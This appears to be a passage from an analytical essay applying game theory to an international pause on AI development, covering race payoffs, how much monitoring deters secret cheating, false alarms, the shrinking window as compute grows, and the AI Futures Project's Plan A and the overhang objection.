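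In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. In the assurance game described earlier, the threshold was four in nine.

But Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that would still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build it. An agreement that reduced the 20 percent chance to 5 percent would persuade it not to, because it wants only to survive. If it also wanted supremacy for its own sake, as the countries in Gan's table do, it might race even if it didn't fear China.

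*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether winning the race would bring supremacy. A leading AI might dominate rivals far behind it but not those close behind. A rival could also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. And if AI improved fast enough for the leader to pull far ahead, the leader would be more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have won.

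One paper starts from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. It lowers the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers involved, but racing is still each side's best choice. It then lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a decisive victory is doubtful, and concludes that racing is no longer dominant. However, racing now only ties with restraint if the rival holds back, and is still better if the rival races. Only a further cut to the payoff for racing alone, or an added benefit from cooperation, would produce an assurance game, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does.

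| Model | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Race | Race | Sole control is worth twice as much as half |
| Abraham and colleagues | Depends on the shared cost | Race | A second racer adds no danger |
| Katzke and Futerman | Hold back | Race | States want survival, not supremacy |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Either | Race | Winning alone is worth no more than mutual restraint |
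| Roussel and colleagues | Depends on C and the lead | Depends on C and the lead | A careful winner causes no catastrophe |

The RAND report is also relevant to another argument in *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*. Rivals in a repeated game can cooperate because each fears losing future cooperation. The essay objects that this requires a game that could go on forever, and that superintelligence would end it.

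That condition is too strict. In RAND's repeated version, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. Cooperation can last even though AGI is certain to arrive eventually. In the example above, a shared cost of 1 leaves a net temptation of 0.6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, cooperation holds as long as a country earns at least 0.07 more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 0.6 more. The essay still has a point, because a country in this model can't make AGI arrive sooner by accelerating, and a real one probably could.

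### How much depends on the simplifications?

The 15 percent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. In those surveys, 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of control, while median estimates for extinction were often around 5 percent.

The model uses the same number for the danger of racing and the speed it brings, so changing that number changes both. For two evenly matched states, the thresholds are 2.9 and 5.2 at a risk of 5 percent, and 0.6 and 21.3 at a risk of 30 percent. In the model, greater danger makes a mutual pause easier to keep but a one-sided pause harder to justify, because the racing rival is also faster. If the danger doubled to 30 percent but racing became no faster, both thresholds would fall, to 0.3 and 3.1. The case for pausing alone therefore depends heavily on how much speed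 a rival gains by racing.

Most of these models have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues defend this on the grounds that few states have the chips and talent to compete, but they expect more players would make a pause less feasible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe one reason, the "unilateralist's curse", in which many can act alone and so the least cautious decides for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a project safe, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 65 percent.

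Having more participants can also help a pause. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) argues that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part. If so, joining becomes more attractive as membership grows, and the first few members gain the least.

Governments are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues note that the four-year election cycle may reward American presidents for choices that are bad for the country in the long run. A state could be in an assurance game while its leaders, or its companies, are in a prisoner's dilemma.

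Treating the choice as all-or-nothing probably makes restraint look harder than it is. Roussel and colleagues suspect that a middle option, in which a state continues development but puts more into safety, would be best under some narrow conditions. In Gan's simulations, a leader can slow down a great deal without losing its lead, which suggests that the conditions may not be so narrow. RAND's model already treats the choice as one of pace, since its cautious option is normal development.

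Roussel and colleagues make a less favourable simplification in assuming that the race ends when one side wins, though they acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. In Gan's simulations, a one-sided pause achieved little when the follower completed its programme. A loser that completed its own would likewise shrink the leader's advantage in the Subversion world.

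### Danger as governments see it

Governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger and from what their rivals perceive. In the RAND example, accelerating alone was worth 1.6. If one country puts the shared cost at 2 and the other puts it at 1, the first would keep to the normal pace if its rival did, but the second accelerates regardless, so the first does too. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries see the same risks, and they list that assumption as a limitation.

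Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising. They cite the 2023 letter calling for a pause, a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most of this evidence is about the public and experts, and much of it is American, so it is little help in judging how Beijing compares the danger with the prize.

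Officials can fear a rival more than they fear the technology. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some Cold Warriors believed they were "better dead than Red". They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while there is no concrete evidence of it.

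Beliefs about the rival matter just as much in an assurance game, and the evidence about China is disputed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little public sign of such a goal and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they suspect that American companies exaggerate the threat to win favourable policies. Critics of a ban point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though this is weaker evidence of the government's plans than of the company's.

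If China is not racing, an American race could persuade it to start. This is central to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case, because they think restraint makes a rival substantially less likely to race. They consider it unrealistic that a rival would be certain to race regardless, and they take no position on what a state should do in that situation. But a government may face a country outside the pause that is determined to race, and of the models here, only Roussel and colleagues' gives that government a reason to pause anyway.

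## How much monitoring makes secret cheating unprofitable?

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Suppose the two countries in Gan's payoff table have agreed to pause, and one considers advancing in secret. Keeping to the pause is worth 2.5 to it. If it cheats and gets away with it, its payoff is 3.2. If the other country finds out in time and resumes development too, the two countries race, which is worth 1.0 to each.

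Write T for the payoff from cheating successfully, C for mutual restraint, R for the race and p for the chance of timely detection. Cheating doesn't pay if

pR + (1 − p)T ≤ C

which is the same as

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

With these payoffs the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

| Chance of timely detection | Expected payoff from cheating | Payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.20 | 2.50 |
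| 10% | 2.98 | 2.50 |
| 20% | 2.76 | 2.50 |
| 32% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.44 | 2.50 |

The threshold is this low because a cheat gains only 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught. If a race were worth 2.0 instead of 1.0, a cheat would lose less by being caught, and the threshold would rise to 58 percent. If instead sole control of AI were worth 6 rather than 4, the threshold would be 61 percent, and at 10 it would be 79 percent. A government that expects a breakout to win it permanent control of the world, as *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* supposes, might give up cheating only if detection were almost certain.

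Inspectors can't observe these payoffs, which differ between governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has run into this problem. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) reports that IAEA administrators tried to settle on a purely technical standard for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

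### Cheating in a repeated game

Suppose the countries choose again every year, and each learns at the end of the year what the other did. If either defects once, both race forever after. A country that cheats then gets 3.2 in the year it cheats and 1.0 in every later year.

Let δ be the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. If each year is weighted by δ relative to the year before, the average payoff from cheating is (1 − δ)T + δR, which is the earlier expression with δ in place of p. The pause therefore holds if δ is at least 32 percent, so a government would prefer cheating only if it discounted next year's payoffs by more than 68 percent.

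This assumes that cheating is always discovered within a year. If inspectors had only a 10 percent chance of discovering it each year, δ would have to be at least 82 percent.

Repetition also deters cheating only if there is a later round in which to punish the cheat. Suppose the first breakout has a chance k of being decisive, so that the cheat gets 3.2 every year from then on. The condition becomes δ(1 − k) ≥ 32 percent. If k is above 68 percent, no amount of patience is enough. In that case the other side has to discover the cheating before it succeeds, so the speed of detection matters more than the threat of lost cooperation.

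### What each side will pay

Gan's agreement game deals with this harder case, in which a breakout that nobody answers in time settles the matter. It has four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each decides whether to pause or to advance in secret, without seeing the other's choice.
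4. If only one advances, the monitoring may reveal it. The other country can then restart its own programme or keep waiting.

The payoffs are the four from the original table, minus what each country paid for monitoring.

Evidence of cheating turns up at a constant average rate of m findings per month. A finding helps only if it arrives within the response window, the time in which the other country can still answer effectively. If the window is w months long, the chance of a finding within it is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires this chance to be at least 32 percent, which sets a lower bound on monitoring:

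m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w = 0.383 / w

For a 12-month window, the bound is 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, the first finding takes 31 months on average, but there is a 32 percent chance of one within the first 12.

Gan sets the cost of monitoring to each country at 27m. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the amount by which the pause beats a race, so m can be at most 0.056. This upper bound equals the lower bound when the window is 6.89 months long. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

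| Response window | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country | Payoff after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 9 months | 0.043 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 6.89 months | 0.056 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 4.4 months | 0.087 | 2.35 | 0.15 |

The last row describes a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader. Monitoring could still deter it from cheating secretly, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

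No evidence supports the figure of 27, and the result is sensitive to it. Halving it reduces the critical window to 3.45 months and makes the agreement in the last row possible. Doubling it raises the critical window to 13.8 months, and an agreement with a 12-month window can't start. The critical window would also rise, to 11.15 months, if the leader expected 60 percent of strategic control in a race, because the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat.

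Gan measures the follower's window for a secret advance as its catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. A two-month delay in restarting therefore shortens the window by two months, and the catch-up time itself shrinks as chips accumulate during the pause.

This measure counts being overtaken as losing, which may be too pessimistic. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nothing left to copy and its own research is slow. The 6.89-month figure therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to coerce or attack its rival.

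### Would the other country really restart?

Detection does not deter cheating if the country that discovers it would rather do nothing. A 1989 American government assessment, which Gan cites, made a similar point about START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It distinguished between collecting information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

In the agreement game, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so the threat to restart is credible.

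The threat to join the race would stop being credible if a race were dangerous enough. With the other inputs unchanged, a country that kept its word does equally well by joining in or by letting the cheating country go ahead when a race has a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Above that, it does better to let the cheating country go ahead, because joining in would probably kill everyone. The cheating country can foresee this, so even perfect monitoring wouldn't deter it.

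The 40 percent risk in the payoff table is well below this limit, but the 80 percent risk of a race in Gan's simulation is not. When he puts the simulated risks into the game, no amount of monitoring supports an agreement at first. The threat to race a cheater becomes credible only once safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable. People usually want a pause because they believe the danger is extreme, but that belief can undermine the threat that deters cheating. A country that holds it would need another way to respond to cheating.

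### Deterrence is not assurance

At the 32 percent threshold, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of success. Whether monitoring deters a rational rival is therefore a separate question from how much assurance it provides, which depends on how likely cheating is to succeed if the rival tries regardless. A rival might do so because it values victory more than anyone thought or because one ministry acts without the others.

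Assurance costs much more than deterrence. With a 12-month window, reducing a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent takes 0.19 findings per month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. This would cost each country 5.2, but the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Neither country would pay more than that 1.5, which buys a 49 percent chance of detection. The price of monitoring would have to fall by about 70 percent to make the 10 percent standard affordable.

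Even for deterrence, the bare minimum is fragile, because a country also has to worry that its rival will cheat. With a 50 percent chance of timely detection, the game looks like this:

| | B pauses | B advances in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.8, 2.1 |
| **A advances in secret** | 2.1, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Gan notes that racing is still an equilibrium once the agreement is in force, no matter how much monitoring it includes.

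More monitoring reduces how much the countries need to trust each other. At the deterrence threshold of exactly 32 percent, a country complies only if it is certain that its rival will. At 40 percent monitoring, it complies if it sees at least a 57 percent chance that its rival will. That minimum falls to 33 percent at 50 percent monitoring and to 7 percent at 80 percent monitoring. Monitoring beyond the threshold is therefore useful even between two rational governments, provided they can afford it.

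### Inspectors with limited visits

Inspection games are models in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules and who plans around the inspections. They began in arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Melvin Dresher (1962) worked out how to spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events. His example is a ban on nuclear tests under which inspectors can examine only some of the suspicious earth tremors.

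von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version of this game. Suppose an inspector has one visit to make in four quarters. A state gains 1 from a violation that goes unnoticed and loses 1 if the inspector comes in the same quarter. The inspector's best plan is to visit with a probability of 20 percent in each of the first three quarters and 40 percent in the last. The state can still expect to gain 0.6 by violating. With two visits it can expect 0.27, with three 0.07, and only with four does the gain disappear.

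A heavier penalty reduces the gain without removing it. If the penalty for detection were 10 instead of 1, the state could still expect to gain 0.21 against a single visit, because it can count visits and, after the last one, cheat without risk of detection for the rest of the year. In Gan's game monitoring continues at the same rate throughout, so there is no safe period to wait for. An agreement that gave each side a published annual quota of inspections would create a safe period once the quota was used up.

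The 32 percent threshold also follows from a model of arms-control verification in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). In the model, a state gains d from undetected cheating and loses b if inspectors detect it. It complies if the chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + d/b). With d = 0.7 and b = 1.5, this is 68 percent, so the chance of detection must be above 32 percent.

Nuclear inspectors also face the practical problem of detecting cheating in time. Avenhaus and Krieger describe European stores of spent reactor fuel. Each sealed cask holds 19 fuel elements, and a single element contains roughly as much plutonium as inspectors consider enough for a nuclear device. Inspectors take a full inventory once a year and can check the seals at each quarter in between. Without these extra visits, a state that broke a seal right after the inventory would go undetected for a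 year. One extra visit at a random quarter would cut the expected detection time to 5.5 months, if it never missed a broken seal.

In practice, inspectors have time to check only some seals. To keep the expected time to discovery at six months in a store with 100 casks, they could make one extra visit and check 84 seals, two and check 50 each time, or three and check 46 each time. More visits mean more checks in total, but each visit is shorter. An average of six months would not be a sufficient standard for a pause on AI, because what matters is the chance of discovery before the response window closes.

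### When an alarm may be false

Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is true, and lists false findings among the things that could make cooperation harder. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of a statistical test, which can miss a violation or raise an alarm about a state that has complied.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is cheating. A low figure is reasonable for a working treaty, since inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, according to *Inspector Leadership*. Suppose also that monitoring raises an alarm for 80 percent of cheats and 10 percent of countries that comply. Out of 1,000 such cases:

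| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival cheats | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rival complies | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, which is about 30 percent.

A country that restarts after a correct alarm gets 1.0 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.4. If the alarm is false, restarting turns a pause worth 2.5 into a race worth 1.0, a loss of 1.5. The country should therefore restart only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival is cheating. After one alarm it is 30 percent sure, so it should wait. But the monitoring doesn't deter a rival that knows this, even though the 80 percent detection rate is far above the threshold of 32 percent.

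One remedy is to require more evidence. If four members of an agreement assessed the rival independently, each with the same error rates, and acted only when at least three raised an alarm, they would detect 82 percent of cheats and wrongly accuse 0.4 percent of compliant countries. When they acted, they would be right 92 percent of the time. But allies who share intelligence tend to make the same mistakes, so their assessments may not be independent.

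The voting rule also matters, because requiring fewer votes to retaliate makes the threat more credible but mistaken retaliation more likely. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate against a suspected attack. In most of the cases it considers, a four-member coalition that needs only two votes retaliates against a real attack about 92 percent of the time. In the example above, a coalition that required two votes out of four would detect 97 percent of cheats, but half of its alarms would be false.

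Another remedy is to follow up each alarm with a better inspection. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes this for finding nuclear warheads on satellites. Its design has a 90 percent chance of detecting a single warhead in a whole constellation and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. With so many satellites, that rate could produce about ten false alarms. If one satellite carried a warhead, as few as one alarm in twelve would be real. A second inspection, at closer range or with a higher dose of radiation, would determine which alarms were real. Under a pause, each follow-up would use up part of the response window.

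A cheat can also exploit inspectors' need to limit false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers a case in which inspectors must keep false alarms below 5 percent. The host country can choose an arrangement that forces them to set their alarm threshold as high as possible, which reduces their chance of detecting a diversion. An AI developer might do something similar by filling its data centres with permitted work that resembles forbidden training.

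An inspector who is certain that a state complies would prefer not to inspect, because inspecting could only produce false alarms, which hurt both sides. The state would then have no reason to comply. Avenhaus shows that full compliance is therefore not an equilibrium when the inspector doesn't commit in advance. It becomes one if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces the test's sensitivity beforehand.

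A pause would need a similar commitment to respond to alarms, because a country that fully trusted its rival would dismiss every alarm. If both countries could commit to racing after any alarm, a 10 percent false-alarm rate would raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 32 to 39 percent. The required rate rises because compliance is less valuable when a country that complies may end up in a race anyway.

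*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies cooperation of this kind in a cartel. Its members can't tell whether a low price means that someone has cheated by selling too much or that demand is weak. They can sustain the cartel by suspending cooperation for a while whenever the price falls below a trigger level. These price wars break out even though nobody has cheated, but without them cheating would be profitable.

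Temporary punishment does much better than permanent punishment when alarms can be false. In the yearly game with δ at 90 percent, 80 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms, the average payoff from complying is 1.79 if every alarm leads to a permanent race. If every alarm leads to one year of racing, the average is 2.38, and cheating is still unprofitable. A cartel can recover from a price war, but a year of racing might end in a catastrophe or a decisive lead, so AI rivals may not be able to use this solution unless their temporary response is milder than a race.

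### Heavier penalties can drive members away

The members of an agreement could also punish a cheat in some way that goes beyond restarting their own programmes. Suppose the penalty takes a further amount F from any country that sets off an alarm, rightly or wrongly. With a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the required chance of detection becomes

p ≥ (0.7 + 0.1 × (1.5 + F)) / (2.2 + F)

A country that complies can expect 2.5 − 0.1 × (1.5 + F), before it pays for monitoring.

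| Extra penalty (F) | Detection needed | Payoff from joining and complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 2.35 |
| 1 | 30% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 19% | 1.85 |
| 10 | 15% | 1.35 |
| 15 | 14% | 0.85 |

In the last row, a country that intends to comply would rather stay out of the pause and race, for a payoff of 1.0. The largest penalty it would accept is 13.5, or less if it also has to pay for monitoring. No penalty can bring the detection rate needed below 10 percent, because at that rate the system accuses honest countries as often as cheats, so the penalty gives countries no reason to comply.

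Reducing false alarms eases this conflict more than any choice of penalty. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a compliant country would accept a penalty of up to 148.5. Better detection also deters cheating without making membership less attractive, if it isn't too expensive.

Heavy penalties also make it tempting to spend less on monitoring. With a penalty of 5, a 19 percent chance of detection is enough for deterrence, but a country that cheats anyway would then go undetected 81 percent of the time. And a penalty written into the agreement binds only those who sign it, so a state that expects false accusations, or wants to keep the option of cheating, can avoid the penalty by not signing.

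## Why does a pause become harder to keep as it goes on?

Monitoring that deters cheating at the start of a pause may not deter it two years later. The pause stops capability research but not chip production, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips and needs less time for a breakout. Gan calls this the agreement clock.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is close to recent growth. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Under Gan's rule for converting compute into research speed, research speed doubles every year if compute doubles every six months.

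In the simplest case, two rivals are equal. Suppose a secret programme that starts on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead. One that starts a year later has twice the research capacity and needs 7.0 months, and one that starts after two years needs 3.9 months.

The time a follower needs to catch up shrinks more slowly if it relies on copying, because extra chips speed up its own research but not diffusion. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader if it starts cheating at once, 8.61 months if it starts after a year and 5.74 months if it starts after two. The capability gap stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only the gap would not see that the catch-up time was shrinking.

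As the response window shrinks, inspectors have to produce findings more often, and the cost rises:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country | Payoff after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.044 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
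| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country. The agreement stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

### What moves the date

Month 18.9 depends heavily on the inputs. Gan varies them one at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
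|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Can't start |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, not 13% | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace | 2.5 |
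| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Can't start |
| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Can't start |
| Leader expects 55% of strategic control in a race | 10.8 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The rows on the follower's own research are the most worrying, because the baseline probably assumes too weak a follower. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower would do research at about 32 percent of the leader's pace, and the agreement would hold only until about month 6. Cheaper monitoring could make up for some of this.

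If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheating country ahead immediately. The outcome then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive, which nobody knows. Gan also holds the time for responding to a cheating leader fixed at 12 months. If that window shrinks as chips accumulate, it can close before the window for responding to a cheating follower, and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

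Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable instead of making cheating slower. The agreement commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, and inspectors check this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month mutual pause, this lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoff table, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

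Gan calculates all of these dates with each country's payoffs and the price of monitoring fixed for the whole pause, but a real pause would change both. Inspectors might find cheaper methods, or a new government might care more about winning. Gan also leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement and treats the growth of compute as given, although companies that can't train larger models might buy fewer chips. The direction of the effect is much more reliable than the dates, because the window is shorter by month 24 in every case he tries where it is open at the start.

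### An agreement can come too early

Gan's simulation sets the risk from a race at 80 percent. At that level, a country can't credibly threaten to restart development if another cheats until safety research has made a race more survivable, which takes 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. It ends that early partly because the same research, by making a race less frightening, also reduces what each country will give up to avoid one.

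Something other than the threat to race would have to keep the two countries from cheating for the first six months. A lower estimate of the danger doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the threat would be credible from the first day, but the pause would be worth so little that the agreement would fail at month 0.1. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 5.3.

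### Better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. A programme too small to threaten anyone at the start of a pause could therefore become dangerous without acquiring more chips.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 3.23-fold a year on a mathematics competition, 24.5-fold on another mathematics test, and 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance.

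These figures are a loose guide to what a secret programme could do, because they measure the cost of running a model, not training one, and include savings from cheaper chips. But even a much smaller gain would matter. If the stock of chips quadrupled every year and better algorithms also made each chip four times as useful every year, the effect in Gan's model would be the same as compute doubling every three months, and the agreement would last until month 10.9.

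Greater efficiency also lets powerful models run on hardware that nobody registers. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Training a new frontier model on such chips would be far harder than running an existing one.

A pause on capability research would presumably slow these gains, since developers would run fewer large experiments. A sudden leap by a small secret programme is harder to rule out. One reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that designs that leap ahead on little compute have been rare, and that there is no special reason to expect more of them during a slowdown.

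### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, which includes a five-year pause, as a recommendation, not a prediction. A pause that long is a demanding test because pauses become harder to keep as they go on. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes the steps. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones. The planners expect governments to find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. In the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability. During the pause, which begins in 2035, they use their heavily guarded expert-level systems to work out how to make more advanced AI safe.

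Under the plan, most progress before the pause comes from adding chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains why. Governments can physically watch and guard chips, whereas algorithms leak to secret programmes. Extra chips also let developers choose safer methods that use more compute.

The planners don't expect the pause to be secure indefinitely. They calculate that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the 1.5 percent of chips that escape tracing. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk that a secret programme overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at around 20 percent. A colleague of its author estimates a 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the risk were the same each year, that would be about 29 percent over five years.

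According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the plan has the world's stock of compute growing about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. Most of this growth comes before the pause. From 2034 the stock grows by 26 to 100 percent a year, doubling about every 18 months at the midpoint of that range.

At that rate, Gan's formula moves the closing date from month 12.4 to about month 31 for equal rivals and a decisive lead of 12 months. For a follower six months behind, his equations give roughly month 50. The equal-rivals case is probably the better guide, because Plan A makes algorithms public and leaves China with 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040, compared with 35 percent for the United States. If monitoring cost half as much, the date for equal rivals would be about month 69, after the pause had ended.

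This calculation may still be too favorable to Plan A. The countries in Gan's example pause with AI that automates coding, while Plan A pauses with AI at the level of top experts, which in his model makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. A breakout under Plan A might therefore take far less than 12 months.

### The overhang objection

Accumulated chips could also make the end of a pause dangerous, even if nobody cheats. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates this worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on AI progress that governments then lift completely. Hardware improves during the ban, so when it ends developers can immediately train systems with much more compute than before. Capability jumps back to its old trend, leaving little time to notice and correct mistakes.

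Nora Belrose, quoted in PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures*, points out that graphics chips' performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, chips would deliver 16 times as much performance per dollar after a ten-year pause. That figure leaves out growth in the number of chips, which matters more. In Gan's simulation, a leader that restarts after a 36-month pause needs only 3.6 months to make progress that would originally have taken 18.

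Forethought applies the objection to Plan A. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes AI-driven progress about five times as fast. On that estimate, progress would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. If the deal collapsed, a transition that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. Even under Gan's milder rule, progress would be 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040, when a year's progress would take less than four days.

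Algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies may research new ones but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once. It could also use the large data centres it had openly declared, so its breakout could be much faster than a small secret programme's.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI progress would have been otherwise. Forethought notes that if rapid progress would almost certainly be fatal anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. If the danger would otherwise have been 10 percent, perhaps because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the stored chips could make things much worse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* agrees that a badly managed slowdown could leave the world in more danger than no slowdown.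 But it puts the chance of a great future at 20 percent without a slowdown, 50 percent with a crude ten-year one and 95 percent with a well-executed Plan A.

Gan's simulated risks keep falling as a mutual pause gets longer, from 27 percent after 12 months to 1.5 percent after 48, despite the extra chips. This doesn't settle the objection, because the result largely follows from his model's assumptions. In the model, each step in capability is equally dangerous whether developers take it quickly or slowly, and speed does harm only by leaving less time for safety research. People who worry about overhang think speed is also dangerous in other ways, for example because institutions can't react in time.

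The objection has little historical support. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for jumps of this kind after interruptions to other technologies and concludes that there are none. The discussion of that study mentions land speed records as a partial exception, although the jump didn't last, and the American navy between the world wars as a doubtful one. This is some evidence against a general tendency to catch up, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where the main input could keep doubling every few months while progress stood still.

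A jump also requires the restriction to disappear suddenly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes this as plausible but far from inevitable. A government might repeal a limit on training or let it expire. It could instead raise the limit in steps, which would spread the jump out, but only if the agreement lasted long enough for a gradual exit.

### Keeping the stored compute under control

Plan A deals with the stored compute by making it easy to destroy. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so each country's chips are within its rival's reach. If the deal collapses, both sides are supposed to lose these data centres and fall back on smaller reserves that reflect the balance of power before the deal.

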